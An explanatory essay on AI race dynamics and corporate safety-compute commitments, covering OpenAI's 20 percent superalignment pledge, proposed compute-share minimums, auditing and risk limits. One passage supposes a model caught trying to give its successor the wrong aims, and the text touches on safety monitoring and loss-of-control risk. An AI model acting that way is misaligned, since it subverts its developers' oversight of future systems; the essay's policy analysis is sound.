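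Both companies stopped important work without waiting for a rule that bound their rivals, which disproves the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. But a pause of a few weeks barely reduces a company's lead, and the race models are about delays of many months. OpenAI was also responding to specific failures of control, and continuing could have harmed its business. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would give up a year of progress because of a danger that nobody had seen yet.

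On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects them to race as fast as before, though audits could still lower the risk by making companies more careful. A rule on how much compute must go to safety would add the problems of measuring that compute and enforcing the rule.

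### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful ones would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most powerful models. On this view, a company that cares about safety has to build dangerous systems to influence how everyone builds them.

The argument has some force. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and a government is more likely to listen to a company that makes them. But the same reasoning can justify any speed, because a company that falls behind always loses some influence. Every company can also think of itself as the careful one. If two companies both accept the argument, each one's attempt to stay ahead gives the other a reason to go faster.

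*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing may not serve the racer's interests, because it makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than they look. Supporters of racing often doubt that there is an alternative. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The paper disputes the idea that an arms race rules out slowing down.

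Gan's baseline provides a test of the frontier argument. Suppose three laboratories are level and the careful one slips a month behind, too little for the others to react to. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 74.3 percent. If there is no catastrophe, the careful laboratory's chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Suppose also that a win by the careful laboratory guarantees a good future. Keeping up for that month then improves the world's prospects only if a rival's win would lead to a good future less than about 21 percent of the time.

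A company would need a very low opinion of its competitors to pass that test. The calculation leaves out the good a company can do during the race, such as developing safeguards that its rivals copy, and it relies on Gan's invented risk figures. Still, it shows that a company has to estimate how much danger its own speed adds, how much influence it gains from a month, and how much worse its rivals would be.

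A lead also lets developers be cautious with less risk of being overtaken. If the leaders stopped developing stronger models, a rival would take roughly a year to catch up, according to an AI Futures Project estimate that Gan cites. A single American company can't count on that year, because its American competitors may be only weeks behind. If the American companies all slowed down together, they could use part of the year for safety work and still be ahead. A company that wants to stay at the frontier for safety's sake could also announce in advance what level of danger would make it stop, as Anthropic did in 2023.

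## Fixing a safety share and checking that it is kept

A company can also promise in advance how much it will spend on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it then had to research on controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Ten months later it closed the team at the centre of that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise, and the promise's wording makes that claim hard to disprove.

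### What a commitment has to settle

The company first has to choose between promising an amount of compute and promising a share. When total compute grows as fast as it does at the leading laboratories, this choice matters more than the percentage. If the total doubles every six months, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent shrinks as a share:

share after *t* months = 20% × 2^(−t/6)

| Date | Total compute | 20 units as a share of the total | What 20 percent of the total would be |
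|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| January 2024 | 200 | 10% | 40 |
| July 2024 | 400 | 5% | 80 |
| July 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 320 |
| July 2026 | 6,400 | 0.3% | 1,280 |
| July 2027 | 25,600 | 0.08% | 5,120 |

OpenAI's compute grew about this fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of its compute at the end of 2023 was equivalent to 20,000 H100 chips, or 1.2 percent of what it had two years later. Its spending has grown a little more slowly, tripling each year according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even at that rate, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 0.25 percent in four years.

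A fixed share of compute for safety grows with the company's total, but it also shrinks if the total falls, which makes it hard for a safety team to plan. A company could prevent such drops by promising the team a tenth of its current compute or the amount it provided the year before, whichever is larger.

The percentage also needs a total to apply to. Twenty percent of Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.8 billion, while 20 percent of its research compute would have been about $1.2 billion. Safety's share of research compute also rises whenever a company moves chips from capability research to customers, even if safety researchers get nothing extra. A share of the research budget, which includes salaries, also counts spending on good researchers who need few chips.

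A promise that runs for several years lets the company put off most of the work. Suppose the company in the table promises to provide 20 units for one full year within the next four. This would take about 9 percent of its compute in the first year but only 0.14 percent in the fourth. If it waited until the fourth, safety researchers would get the chips after most of the more powerful models had arrived. Gan's model favours early spending partly for this reason. A minimum for every quarter would remove most of the temptation to wait.

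The company also has to say who will check that the share is kept. Its records can show how many chips each job used and for how long, but somebody has to decide whether the job was safety research.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

The pledge comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. OpenAI wanted to solve this problem for superintelligent systems within four years, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it. The plan depended on that compute because the team intended to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale.

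In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the safety team never got close to that share, according to six people familiar with the team. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

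One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first, with most of the compute coming in the last year.

The team also depended on Sutskever, because nobody else on it had enough influence in the company to win arguments about chips. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five sources said the team's shortage of compute then got worse, while another said it had been bad from the start.

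Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company described this as folding them into its broader research arm. Working alongside the people who build new models may give safety researchers more influence over those models, but there is no longer a separate team whose budget can be compared with the 20 percent.

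That summer, five American senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what the real percentage was. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz published their letter. OpenAI didn't give a percentage in its reply, but said it would continue to uphold the commitment "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reports that Altman posted at the same time that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

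The original announcement partly supports that defence, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is much broader and could include the filters on a chatbot. Altman also left the words "secured to date" out of his post. Taken literally, he promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which by the end of 2025 would have been 340,000 H100s instead of 20,000.

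Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, but Leike's public complaint supports their account and is good evidence that OpenAI left the team short of compute. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027. If the promise meant running a fifth of the 2023 stock for all four years, and OpenAI's compute doubles every six months, the company could provide the entire amount in the final year with about 0.6 percent of that year's compute.

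OpenAI could have prevented most of this argument by adding one sentence that promised 20 percent of the chip-hours available in each quarter to research on superintelligence alone, with an outside auditor to publish the figure.

### How large a share?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. A third of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost almost $2 billion, more than five times the safety spending implied by its July share. The proposal is a judgment about priorities and isn't based on an estimate of how much risk the next dollar would remove, so a company can't use it to work out whether a quarter would do nearly as much good as a third.

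In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed legal minimums for how companies divide their total compute. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The large customer share is meant to slow development while letting companies keep earning money. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits, which would help the outside researchers who now pay high rents for chips.

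These minimums would be a drastic change for Anthropic, where paying and free users together accounted for at most 34 percent of compute spending in early 2026 and safety research accounted for about 4 percent. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety minimum at around 5 percent and raise it only if the published work advanced safety without advancing capability much. It chose 5 percent because little would be lost even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability.

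A percentage limit on capability research becomes less restrictive as total compute grows. Suppose a laboratory has to cut capability research from 60 percent of its compute to 5 percent, a twelvefold reduction. If its total compute doubles every six months, 5 percent will equal the original amount after about 21 months. The AI Futures Project also assumes that published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute, which shortens the time to under 16 months. A fixed share is therefore a good way to keep safety research from being outgrown, but it doesn't hold capability research back for long. The group wants the government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares, which would help if officials could do it quickly enough.

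Companies could also try to get round the customer minimum. A company might pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, count that as customer use and then train on the data. The AI Futures Project would stop this by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers to set a threshold in advance instead of a fixed share. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from the dangerous research to serving customers, building new applications, or research that makes models safer or helps society withstand attacks.

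A threshold places very little burden on companies if the danger never appears, and people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what to do if it improves very fast. But somebody has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments wait for AI to automate coding completely, AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that coding has been fully automated.

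Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the think tank's proposals and admit they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. Most of their recommendations are preparations, such as giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. In early 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute in under two days.

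### Telling safety work from capability research

Much of the research that makes models safer also makes them more useful. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers train a model, among its techniques for alignment. It also made chatbots much better products. A company that spends a million chip-hours on this technique could honestly describe the work as safety research or as product development.

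A laboratory can change its safety share a great deal by reclassifying research, without changing how it uses its compute. Suppose 6 percent of its research compute goes to work that is clearly about safety, 74 percent to work that is clearly about capability and 20 percent to work that serves both. Its safety share is 6 percent if it counts the mixed work as capability research, as Anthropic did with work that served both purposes equally, and 26 percent if it counts the mixed work as safety research.

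Safeguards on running systems can also fill most of a safety share without funding any research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the company's estimate for its new monitoring. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use 20 units for every 100 units of other work, or almost 17 percent of the total. OpenAI could then come close to a 20 percent safety share without running any safety experiments. Monitoring lowers risk, so a company should get credit for it, but researchers learn little from it about controlling stronger models. Separate minimums for research and safeguards would stop a company from counting spending on one toward the other.

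A regulator would struggle to settle these questions because the company knows far more about its own projects. Getting the answers right is also worth some trouble. Gan found that committing to a share before knowing how well safety research works does little harm, except when the safety work also advances capability.

### Publication, auditors and counting papers

To avoid the problem of classification, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with every competitor. For example, if an experiment costs $10 million and gives the company a $30 million advantage when the results stay secret, the company has good reason to call it safety research. If publication cuts the advantage to $4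 million, the experiment loses money.

The auditor then only has to check whether the company has published the work, which is much easier than deciding what counts as safety. But researchers may avoid the most useful experiments. Tests on a company's newest model may depend on production code that the company doesn't want to reveal, so researchers might switch to smaller models that behave differently. The AI Futures Project would let them ask an outside auditor for permission to withhold more, but the auditor would have to make sure that any capability progress was still published. Some safety results, such as a reliable way to defeat a safeguard, would also be dangerous to publish before developers had fixed the problem.

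Publishing all AI research, including capability research, would make checking easier still. A METR staff member argues for this on the blog Planned Obsolescence, drawing on METR's work on a report about the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to explain in advance how each question it asked the companies related to that risk, so it couldn't make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the evidence. A friend of the staff member compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

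But publishing everything would reveal some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and the METR author accepts that it would also give up much of America's lead over China. Few governments would impose that on their own companies to make audits easier.

Auditors working inside the companies could see the same material without publishing it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as how Anthropic divides its compute. The same information about OpenAI would have answered the senators' question. Altman also promised evaluators with "employee-like access", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

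An auditor with this access can look at a project's code and talk to the people running it, which makes false labels much riskier for the company. The auditor still has to judge the mixed work, which few people are qualified to do. The AI Futures Project regards one version of this as a serious alternative to publication. In that version, auditors would also estimate how much each safety project was likely to improve the company's main models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. Auditors who rely on the company's goodwill for access may hesitate to publish a damaging estimate. A law that guaranteed their access and protected employees who reported false figures would make auditors more independent.

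Outsiders can count published papers without inside access. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this in January, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety. The analysis then rounded each estimate to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

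The share of safety work had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind, and clearly fallen at Anthropic. This was surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The analysis suggests that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by what they publish today might rank them equally.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so in an average year one extra safety post moves its share by about 17 percentage points. The count gives a short announcement the same weight as a year-long research project, and it compares blog posts from two companies with papers from a third. Anthropic's share may also have fallen only because its product teams started to write more. If a company publishes 10 safety posts out of 20 one year and 12 out of 40 the next, its safety share falls from 50 to 30 percent even though it has published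 more safety work.

The count omits research that a company keeps private. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the analyst that they had difficulty getting resources and permission to publish, so some of the missing work may be about safety. The analyst acknowledges many of these faults and recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better comparison. Paper counts are useful mainly for finding questions to ask a company. They are too easy to inflate to serve as the test of a legal requirement, because a company can split one project into five short papers.

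### Paying for effort instead of results

Even an accurate safety share measures only what a company spends, so a rule that counts safeguards towards a minimum share can penalize engineers for making safety cheaper. Anthropic, for example, made its classifiers far cheaper to run. Under such a rule, its score would have fallen, and it would have had to find other safety work to use the chips.

A large minimum could also require more research than people can usefully do. A quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.2 billion, roughly six times its estimated spending on safety research compute. If there were too few good experiments, the easiest way to comply would be to run mediocre ones on larger models. An auditor could verify the number of chip-hours and use published code to confirm that the experiments had taken place, but neither check would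 show whether anyone had learned anything from them.

Some waste may still be acceptable. If half of the compute in a 5 percent minimum went to useless experiments, the other half could be far more than a neglected team would get by asking each quarter. OpenAI's superalignment team had experienced researchers and ideas it couldn't test, so a guaranteed supply of chips would probably have been worth some bad experiments. The argument gets weaker as the minimum rises, because teams run their best projects first and the extra compute goes to weaker ones.

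### Limits on risk itself

Governments could instead limit the danger and let companies decide how to meet the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments can make it work. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in a given future period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require that average to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

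A company could then choose whatever lowered its risk most efficiently. It might use an algorithm that needs ten times as much compute but is easier to understand, or withdraw a model it had caught trying to give its successor the wrong aims. Neither step would count for much under a rule about research shares. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe could also go ahead without pointless delay.

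However, the limit would apply to a risk that nobody can measure. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10 percent. The average is 2.3 percent, so the company has to stop. Without the highest estimate, the average is 0.4 percent and the company can carry on. Companies would therefore have a reason to fight over who the assessors were. METR's report on the companies gives no numerical estimates of risk, so assessors would have to start producing them with little practice and no way to check them against results.

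A monthly limit also does less than it seems to if it makes the dangerous period longer. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

If they slowed down to meet the limit, took 30 months and used their full allowance every month, the total would be 60 percent. To keep the total near 40 percent, the figure the AI Futures Project uses as an example, the limit would have to be about 0.6 percent a month. Even that would be far more lenient than the standards in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

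Officials could abuse a system based on expert judgment more easily than one based on compute. A government that disliked a company could find assessors who thought the company was dangerous, and nobody could prove them wrong. A minimum safety share applies to every company equally, and if officials overlook a false report, an investigator can still check it against the chip records.

Under risk limits, companies may also neglect the research that OpenAI's pledge was supposed to protect. A company that has to keep its estimated risk below 1 percent this month will pay for monitoring and tests that lower the estimate, but has much less reason to study systems that don't exist yet. A small minimum for published research would fill that gap, even if a government relied on risk limits for everything else.
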